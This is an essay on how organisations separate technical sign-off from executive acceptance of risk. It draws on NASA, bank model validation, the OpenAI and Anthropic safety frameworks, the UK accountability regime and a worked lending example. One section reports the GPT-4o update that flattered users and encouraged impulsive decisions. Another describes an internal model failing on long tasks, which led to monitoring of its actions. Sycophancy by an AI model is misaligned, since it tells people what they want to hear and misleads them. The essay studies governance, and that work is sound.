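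The meeting had also reversed the burden of proof. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. They couldn't, partly because the discussion compared only the flights with O-ring damage. One of those was the coldest launch, but another had taken place at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little. The commission later included the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

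(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

or about one in 300. The engineers were right, but they hadn't made the strongest case that their own data supported.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less comfortable explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). O-ring damage first appeared in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. Over the following years, engineers and managers repeatedly analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and approved another flight, following the rules each time. Like the hospital that approved ten slightly worse updates, they used each decision as the starting point for the next. Separating the engineers from the managers wouldn't have fixed this problem, because the engineers had been signing off too.

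### NASA's technical authority

NASA made its most important change only after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, which broke up in 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. The investigation board recommended an independent authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

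NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager who wants to accept a risk to people's safety needs the authorities to agree that the technical case is sound and the risk acceptable. The people who will face the risk, or their representatives, must also consent. The manager then formally accepts the risk. Anyone who disagrees can take the dispute to higher levels of the agency, if necessary to its head.

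The system had a difficult test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for a flight of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He argued that the foam mainly threatened the vehicle, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew had this refuge and did not appeal.

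Discovery returned safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since even a fairly dangerous flight usually succeeds. But he made the decision properly. He had heard the objection, had the authority to overrule it, and gave his reasons in public, and Scolese and O'Connor never had to change their finding.

This remedy is expensive because it needs people who understand the system as well as its builders do but work for someone else. Doctronic, whose founders fill both executive roles, would struggle to copy it without hiring outsiders. Consent is also much easier to obtain from seven astronauts, who can study the risk and refuse to fly, than from all the pedestrians in a city.

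### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to set credit limits, price loans and estimate trading losses, and a large bank may have thousands of them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence within the bank.

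Suppose a lending team builds a model that predicts who will default. A validator from another department checks the data and assumptions, compares the predictions with what borrowers did, and finds that the model underestimates defaults among the self-employed. She can approve it for salaried borrowers only. The head of lending then decides whether to use it within that limit, and is accountable for any losses. The validator keeps comparing predictions with results after that, because a model can become less accurate when the economy changes.

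Validators can still give way to pressure from the business. In January 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new method for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio in London, which roughly halved the reported risk. According to the bank's own inquiry, published a year later, the trading unit had pressed for quick approval and the reviewers had settled for limited testing. A spreadsheet also divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated the market's volatility. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year. The reviewers were formally independent but lacked the influence to make the traders wait.

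In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that keeps the principle of independent challenge but is less prescriptive. It excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not to a language model that summarises their applications for a loan officer, even though a bad summary could also lead to a refusal. Banks have to manage language models under their general risk controls.

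Regulators understandably didn't want to set detailed expectations that would be out of date within a year. A validator can't rebuild a language model that the bank rents from another company the way she can rebuild a loan-default model from the bank's own data. But she can still test it on the bank's cases and refuse to approve some uses, and the bank shouldn't need specific guidance before asking her to do so.

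### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a powerful model before its release and write a Capabilities Report on whether it may have reached a dangerous threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

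The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advising on risk from accepting it unusually clearly, and it gives one person the authority to accept it. But the advisory group does more than report evidence. When OpenAI announced the framework, it described the group as advising leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", which is partly a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate. The framework gives the group little help with that judgement. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

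The group's independence is limited. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, can renew those terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. Deciding without the group prevents a slow committee from blocking a launch by never reporting, but it also allows a chief executive in a hurry to go ahead without the advice. A NASA programme manager, by contrast, needs the technical authorities to agree or has to take the dispute higher.

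The quality of the advice also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework is still in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets its legal duties, and in it called the older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

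Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres the company's procedure on a regular Risk Report, which its own specialists draft after assessing the risks. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, then check the draft for gaps and weak reasoning. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

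| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | Staff write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Internal specialists draft the Risk Report |
| Challenging it | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Internal reviewers, usually with some trusted outsiders |
| Accepting the risk | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
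| Board's role | Oversees through a committee and can reverse decisions | Learns of decisions afterwards, but must approve some, along with the Trust |
| What employees can see | A summary, on request | The full report for at least 200 people, and a lightly redacted one for other cleared staff |

The Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, interprets it, approves deployments and handles reports of possible breaches. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior can probably get the chief executive to listen, whereas JPMorgan's reviewers couldn't get the traders to listen. But a founder who helps to direct the research is much less independent of it than NASA's safety chief is of a shuttle programme.

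Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it anonymously. At least one executive who receives these reports must not answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. In February 2026, Anthropic widened these channels and added a way to make informal inquiries. The channels might still not suit an engineer in Boisjoly's position, because they are for reporting breaches of the policy, and a reckless decision may not breach it.

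The companies also handle marginal risk differently. Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve a decision in which marginal risk plays a major role. This seems sensible, because a chief executive under commercial pressure is likely to find comparisons with competitors attractive. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to judge when the role is "major", and the people who want to proceed will usually be the first to do so.

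At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group considers risk from other companies' models as part of its ordinary assessment. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change and that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's framework does not specifically require the board to approve such a change.

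### What twelve companies have written down

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the published policies of twelve developers with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

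The median score among the twelve companies was 20% on governance, which includes who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the largest in the study and the least excusable, because any company can copy a rival's rule about who has to sign, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from advanced AI.

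Most of the twelve companies didn't describe an executive in charge of risk, so the median score on that criterion was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

These scores rate documents, not conduct. A company might have a strong safety team that its policy doesn't mention, or a good policy that its executives ignore. In 1986, NASA had an elaborate written process for certifying that a shuttle was ready to fly, and it would probably have scored well. The scores also reflect only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The documents still matter because outsiders can't hold a company to a veto that it has never written down.

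### Internal use before release

Developers use their models for coding and research long before they sell them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. The people who accept the risk of internal use also get most of the benefit, while outsiders may be harmed without knowing that the model exists.

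OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a small internal trial of a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then wrote new tests, improved the model's behaviour, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The original sign-off may have been accurate about every test it covered, but those tests had not run long enough to find these problems.

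A month later, OpenAI also slowed its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and to early evidence that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Work on Astra had to meet the strictest security rules, and a significant number of jobs stayed paused until they did. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

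OpenAI's new monitoring rules give technical staff, the people closest to the evidence, the unusual power to pause work without first asking an executive to reconsider the risk. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof Boisjoly faced when he had to prove that a launch was dangerous.

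That burden of proof makes sense for training jobs because wrongly pausing one usually wastes only time and money. It would be a poor rule for a system that people depend on from minute to minute, such as one that monitors intensive care patients, because stopping it could hurt them. The 30-minute rule also applies only to what the monitoring detects. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so executives will always have a reason to want less of it.

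Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier Risk Report. It always covers models that do large-scale research fully autonomously. When the company determines that it is using such a model and hasn't yet published an analysis of comparable risks, it must publish one within 30 days. The next Risk Report must examine whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. Outsiders therefore learn the reasoning after the model is in use, which helps them hold the company accountable but doesn't let them object beforehand.

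At the end of November 2026, alongside the pause in general releases, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after finishing each new frontier model before using it for research into AI capabilities. He called this an experiment. He also delayed the main training of the next model by at least six weeks, the step that Lotz (2026) put first in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

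The 14-day wait is the more interesting measure for internal approval. It gives testers time with the model before the researchers who most want it can use it, and it could reveal problems before the model helps build its successor. Two weeks may be too short, because a fault that appears only in long projects could easily take longer to find. The wait also has limited value unless a bad result late in the period can extend it.

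The training delay probably matters less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported a forecast by his group, the AI Futures Project, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He considered Dario's essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

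Even a chief executive who takes risk seriously needs independent challenge, as Amodei's position shows. He writes that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to make it safer. That isn't evidence that Amodei is wrong, but someone whose company depends on the risk being manageable shouldn't be the only person to decide whether it is, and at Anthropic the other person who decides is also an executive. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, but executives still decide whether to accept the risk.

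### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and in early May explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before OpenAI launched the new version, the standard tests looked good, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It chose to launch based on the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

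Given the distinction between sign-off and acceptance, the testers' unease belonged in the evidence. A complete sign-off would have included the findings that users preferred the new version and that several experienced testers disliked its manner, and noted that nobody had measured how often it agreed with something false or harmful. To launch after reading this, an executive would have had to accept an unmeasured risk on behalf of hundreds of millions of people. The executive might still have done so, but would have had a good reason to start with fewer users or to spend a week writing the missing test.

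The numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. People enjoy flattery, so a fault like sycophancy can raise a model's scores with users. Only the testers in this process could have noticed the problem, but their finding was overruled because it wasn't quantitative.

But testers can also be wrong, and a company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little. OpenAI responded by treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trials look good. This gives the testers more weight, but someone still has to decide which misgivings are serious. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, so a reader can't tell who heard the testers' concerns or who accepted the risk.

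The Safety Advisory Group probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had published the current Preparedness Framework ten days before the update, but it deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A change in a chatbot's personality falls well below that. Most of a company's updates will too, so ordinary launches also need a named person to accept the risk.

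### Aurora's observer

In the spring of 2025, Aurora, which develops self-driving technology for lorries, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Its engineers had assembled a safety case that the company said drew on 2.7 million tests. About two weeks after Aurora announced the launch, PACCAR, which made the lorries, asked it to put a person in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts.

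Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, agreed to the request but disputed the need for it. He wrote in May that the company was confident the truck could operate safely without an observer. The person in the seat wouldn't drive, and Aurora's system would still handle everything, including pulling over if something went wrong.

Aurora and PACCAR may not have disagreed about the safety evidence. Aurora's sign-off mainly concerned how well its system drove, while PACCAR was worried about parts of its own vehicle and about a crash being linked to its name, whichever component was at fault. PACCAR could believe all of Aurora's test results and still refuse to accept the remaining risk. Aurora had no authority to accept that risk on PACCAR's behalf, so a better safety case might not have changed PACCAR's decision.

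The observer's purpose is less clear. If that person wasn't supposed to drive, their presence may have reassured PACCAR more than it protected other people on the motorway. A condition on an approval ought to reduce a stated risk, and neither company publicly explained which risk this one reduced or by how much. PACCAR's request was in effect a refusal to accept the risk, but outsiders could learn very little from it about the size of that risk.

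Aurora later announced plans to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer in 2026. This could be reasonable if the new trucks have no prototype parts. But a developer whose partner refuses a risk can also look for a less careful partner, and the public can't tell which has happened unless both manufacturers explain what risks they were asked to accept.

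## How an executive can own a probability of failure

An executive who accepts a failure rate expects a system to harm some people even if everyone involved does their job well. Suppose a British bank wants an AI system to decide 40,000 requests a year from borrowers who have fallen behind on personal loans and want to pay less for a few months. A serious error is a refusal that leaves someone who qualified for help unable to pay for food or heating. The bank ran the system on 40,000 past requests, and reviewers judged that two of its refusals would have been serious errors. An audit suggests that the bank's staff, who take three weeks to reply, make about five serious errors in the same number of requests. The director of lending approves the system for a year and accepts two serious errors.

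She isn't predicting exactly two, because chance alone will make some years worse than others. If errors happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k errors in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

The chance of a year without errors is about 14%, so a director who promised one would break her promise about six times in seven. She can promise that the estimate is honest and that the bank will act if errors far exceed it. She also owes an explanation and compensation to any borrower the system harms, even if the decision to deploy it was sound, because the borrowers never agreed to that decision.

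### Judging a decision by its result

Suppose the system wrongly refuses a man in January, and he turns off his heating and ends up in hospital with pneumonia. If the director had read the test results and compared them with the staff's record before she signed, her decision was as good as it would have been had he stayed well. Many people will conclude that she was reckless, but his illness isn't evidence of what she knew when she signed. A year without errors wouldn't excuse a director who had never opened the test report.

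*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people can judge a decision independently of its outcome. In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both cases.

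Four more experiments varied the decisions and the way people judged them.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | Ratings 0.7 points higher, on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, and the importance of the arguments for and against | Ratings 3.5 to 5 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30 |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles on a fair roulette wheel | Ratings 9.9 points higher, on the same scale |
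| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, and how competent the doctor would be in future | Decisions 2.9 points higher on the same scale, competence 3.4 points higher out of 100 |
| 5 | 111 | Another student's choices between two decks of cards | After wins, 18 people became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 less willing; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

When a roulette wheel decides the outcome, nobody can suspect the gambler of missing a warning sign. People still rated a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even gave a lower rating to a man who took the safe $200 if they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

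In the fifth experiment, the bias led people to trust the wrong person. Drawing a red card won $20. One deck was half red and half black, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, another student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card, so the student who lost had chosen better than the student who won. Yet after the losses, 12 people became less willing to let that student choose for them and 3 became more willing, while after the wins 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

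In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, seven of the eight participants who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. The samples were small, and almost half the matched pairs of cases in that experiment got identical ratings, partly because people remembered their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online, without asking each person to rate both outcomes, and found the bias again.

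Outcomes can sometimes help in judging a decision, as Baron and Hershey point out. If nobody else knows what information a decision-maker had, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to lie about what they knew. A record the director signs before launch removes much of this guesswork. Outcomes are also informative when the same decision repeats. One serious error at the bank is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, but six would be strong evidence.

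### Which count should reopen the approval

The director needs to set the number of errors at which the bank will stop relying on her original decision. She has to balance false alarms against missed faults, as with the stop rule for a staged rollout.

| Errors in a year | Chance at the accepted rate (2 a year) | Chance if the rate has doubled (4) | Chance if the rate has tripled (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
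| 3 or more | 32% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |

Six errors in a year should reopen the approval, because chance would produce that many in only about one year in 60. Three should not, because three or more would occur in about one year in three even if nothing had changed, and after a few false alarms staff would probably stop taking the trigger seriously.

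But a trigger of six errors would miss a doubled error rate almost four times in five. The bank can catch more of these cases by adding a smaller response at a lower number. At four errors, someone outside the lending team could spend a week checking whether the cases share a cause. At six, the approval would lapse and staff would take over the requests until somebody accepted the risk again. The bank could also suspend the system after three errors in one calendar month, which would catch a sudden fault sooner. If errors stayed at the accepted rate, this rule would suspend the system in fewer than one year in a hundred.

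The right trigger also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Here, a false alarm makes borrowers wait three weeks for an answer, which is bad but tolerable. If each error killed someone and the bank had a good alternative, the full stop should come at four or five.

The bank can reopen the approval without abandoning the system. If six errors occur in the first 40,000 live requests, the bank has now seen eight in 80,000, counting the tests, and its best estimate rises from two errors a year to four. The director could reasonably accept four, since her staff make about five. But accepting four is a new decision about a higher risk, and she should have to sign for it.

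She has to set the trigger in advance because almost any count is easy to explain afterwards. By the sixth error, she could say that one borrower had mistyped his income, that another had a very unusual job, and that staff used to do nearly as badly. All of this might be true, but the two errors she expected would have had explanations too. A trigger also protects the system if the bank is tempted to scrap it after the man with pneumonia appears in the newspapers, even though it harms fewer people than the bank's staff did.

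The trigger works only if the bank finds the errors. If the bank relies on complaints and learns of only about half the errors, it will count about three a year when the true rate has tripled to six, and the chance that its count reaches six in a year falls from 55% to about 8%. Somebody also has to be responsible for the count. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank where a fraud-detection model worked well, but staff left some of its alerts unresolved because no team was clearly responsible for the next step.

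### What the signed acceptance should record

The director's signed acceptance should contain enough detail for a stranger to reconstruct her decision without knowing how it turned out.

| Entry | What the director could write |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the system, for personal-loan customers who want lower payments for up to six months. It may not handle mortgages. |
| Estimated rate and uncertainty | Two serious errors per 40,000 requests. The tests are consistent with anything from about 0.2 to 7. |
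| Exposure | No more than 40,000 requests during the year. |
| Who bears the harm | Borrowers in arrears, many of them ill or out of work, who did not choose the system. The bank will compensate them. |
| Conditions | Staff phone every borrower the system refuses within two weeks, and can reverse the refusal during the call. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the supplier changes the model, whichever comes first. |
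| Stop triggers | Independent review at four errors. Staff take over at six in the year, or three in a calendar month. |

She should also record her reasons, including the staff's five errors and three-week delays. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether she compared the system with the alternatives or chose the number two arbitrarily.

Like Waymo's cap on miles, the limit on exposure controls how many people the system can harm. If a recession doubled the number of requests to 80,000, the same system would make about four serious errors a year and reach the trigger of six in about 21% of years. The bank should ask the director to accept the larger number before the system handles the extra requests.

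An expiry date on the director's acceptance forces someone to look at the new evidence and sign again. Without one, the acceptance would last until somebody objected, and by then the director might have left. The bank should also require a new signature whenever a new director takes over, because her successor cannot sensibly answer for a probability of failure he has never examined.

### How the US military matches risk to rank

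A company also has to decide how senior the signer must be. The US Defense Department has a system for this, based on the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. The standard dates from 2012, and the current version is Change 1 of 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's catalogue lists as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

Engineers first rate each hazard by how bad an accident would be and how often it is likely to happen. "Catastrophic" includes deaths, "critical" includes permanent partial disability, and "marginal" includes injuries that make someone miss at least a day of work. The engineers then use both ratings to look up the hazard's level of risk in a matrix.

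| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard defers to the department's 5000 series of instructions on who may accept each level of risk. Under a 2013 instruction, a programme manager could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks to the component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole service such as the Army. The appropriate official had to accept the risk before anyone was exposed to it.

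If the bank followed this scheme, its director might not be allowed to sign. A harm that happens twice a year will occur several times during the system's life, which makes it "probable". The risk is then serious if a typical victim misses a few days' work through illness, and high if the victims die. Either level would exceed a programme manager's authority, so the bank would probably have to send the decision to its chief executive.

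According to AcqNotes, a reference site on military procurement, a representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The bank could copy this by asking a debt-advice charity to speak for borrowers. If a risk proves higher or lower than expected once the system is in use, the appropriate official must accept the revised risk. At the bank, a rise from two errors to four would likewise need a new signature, possibly from someone more senior.

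The matrix is vulnerable because the rating decides who has to sign. If a programme manager persuades his engineers that a critical hazard is "remote" instead of "occasional", the risk drops from serious to medium and he can accept it himself. The categories are also very broad. On the standard's example numerical scale, "remote" covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a million over the life of an item. The people who choose the rating should therefore not work for the person who benefits from a low one.

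The chance that a particular software function will fail is hard to estimate, so the standard doesn't rely on probability alone for software. Engineers consider how much control the software has over something dangerous and how bad an accident could be. These two factors determine how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. If they skip required work on the most critical software, they must record its contribution to the risk as high. This would be a good rule for AI systems, because it makes missing evidence a reason to ask someone more senior.

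### "Reasonable steps" in British finance

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, every senior manager at a regulated firm has written responsibilities. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against a senior manager personally if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for managing the activity where the breach occurred, and that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent it. Parliament abandoned an earlier version of the regime that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably.

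In its enforcement guidance, the FCA asks what a competent manager would have done in that position at that time. This legal test separates a decision from its outcome. The director can have a bad year without personally doing anything wrong, but she would struggle to defend herself if she had ignored her own trigger after the sixth error.

A case from before the current wave of AI shows how the test applies to a go-live decision. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB's supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but parts of its letter only described what it expected of its subcontractors. Abarca hadn't pressed for better evidence. The failed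 migration prompted the investigation, but the regulator fined him for how he handled the evidence beforehand. An executive who relies on an AI supplier's assurance could easily make the same mistake.

More than one person may be accountable for the same AI system. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that, at larger firms, the FCA places AI within the responsibilities of the operations and risk chiefs. The FCA also expects every senior manager to take reasonable steps to control the use of AI in their own part of the business. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager is unlikely to avoid accountability by blaming whoever runs the computer systems. But when accountability is shared, the lending, operations and risk chiefs could each assume that another of them has checked the failure rate, so the signed acceptance should name the executive who accepted that rate.

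During 2026 the FCA repeatedly confirmed that senior managers are accountable for AI, but gave them less guidance on how to meet that responsibility. A January report by Parliament's Treasury Committee quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026). The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

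In July the Mills Review, led by an FCA executive at the board's request, recommended that the regulator clarify how the regime applies "once decisions are distributed across systems", according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the review means that firms should continuously monitor a system's outcomes after validating it at launch, and be able to show how their senior managers take reasonable steps. The bank's phone calls and error count would be a good start towards doing this.

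On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in governance and accountability, the treatment of vulnerable customers, and operational resilience (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). Lawyers warned that enforcement could follow, because the regulator had found failings at more than 200 firms (Law360, *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, had already asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" (Brusnahan, *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*).

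The FCA returned to the subject on 24 November, this time on agentic AI, which can act on a customer's or firm's behalf. It reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The director therefore knows she is accountable but can't be sure a test on 40,000 past requests was enough. The regulator has good reasons for not giving a number, because a sufficient test for a savings chatbot might be far too small for a system that refuses help to people in debt. A detailed acceptance record is probably her best protection, since it shows which steps she took and why they seemed reasonable at the time.

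### Who companies think is responsible

Surveys differ widely on who is responsible for AI, partly because their questions differ. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed almost 120 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 84% had an accountable person for their "AI framework", meaning their general rules for using AI. When the regulators asked who was accountable for particular uses, 72% of firms named their executive leadership, but most named at least three people or bodies. A firm could therefore report having an accountable person and still be unable to say who had accepted two serious errors a year.

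For *The state of AI* (2025), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people around the world in July 2024 and asked who was responsible for "overseeing AI governance". Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% named the chief executive and 17% the board. These figures are much lower than the British one, but they don't show that British banks are better run, because McKinsey covered many industries, most of them without a personal accountability regime, and someone who oversees governance may have no say in a particular launch.

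Both surveys are two years old, and both have sponsors with an interest in the subject. Firms may want to look well organised to their regulators, while McKinsey sells advice on AI. The surveys also covered who holds a role, not who takes the blame after a failure. There is even less agreement about blame. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) compared several studies, whose answers included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. An executive who expects someone else to take the blame has less reason to read the test report, so a company should settle who will take it before the launch.

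### Whether a number gives false precision

The estimate of two serious errors a year is based on only two events. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 7, so the system could be far better than the staff or somewhat worse. An executive who sees only the estimate may feel more certain than she should. The count also depends on which past refusals the reviewer judged "serious", and a stricter reviewer might have counted four.

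Estimates of the space shuttle's risk were an especially bad case of false precision. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers' figure was badly wrong, but giving it as a number made the mistake visible. Feynman pointed out that at odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. If the managers had called the risk "very low" and the engineers had called it "acceptable", the two groups might never have noticed that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

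The best way to avoid false precision is to report the range and check whether the decision would still hold at its upper end. The bank's might not, because seven serious errors a year would be more than the staff's estimated five. The director could pay for a larger test. If the system made eight serious errors in 160,000 past requests, the estimate would still be two a year, but the interval would shrink to between about 0.9 and 3.9, which is entirely below the staff's estimate. If the bank doesn't have that many past requests, she could first approve the system for only 5,000 live ones, to limit how many people a bad estimate could hurt.

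For some harms, such as the catastrophes that frontier AI developers worry about, nobody has enough data to estimate a useful range. A figure such as 0.3% would then be mostly opinion, and giving it to one decimal place would be misleading. The executive should state that the estimate is a judgement, name the people who made it, and record how much their estimates differed. If five experts give figures between 0.01% and 5%, their disagreement is more informative than the average.

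### Bonuses for launching

A well-designed record can still fail if the person who signs it earns more by launching. Suppose the director will get a £50,000 bonus if the system goes live, and will lose the same amount the following year if it reaches six errors. At the accepted error rate, her expected penalty is about £800. If the true rate is three times that, her expected penalty is about £28,000, so she still expects to gain about £22,000 by launching. The penalty would have to exceed £90,000 to make launching the worse system unprofitable for her, assuming the bank finds every error.

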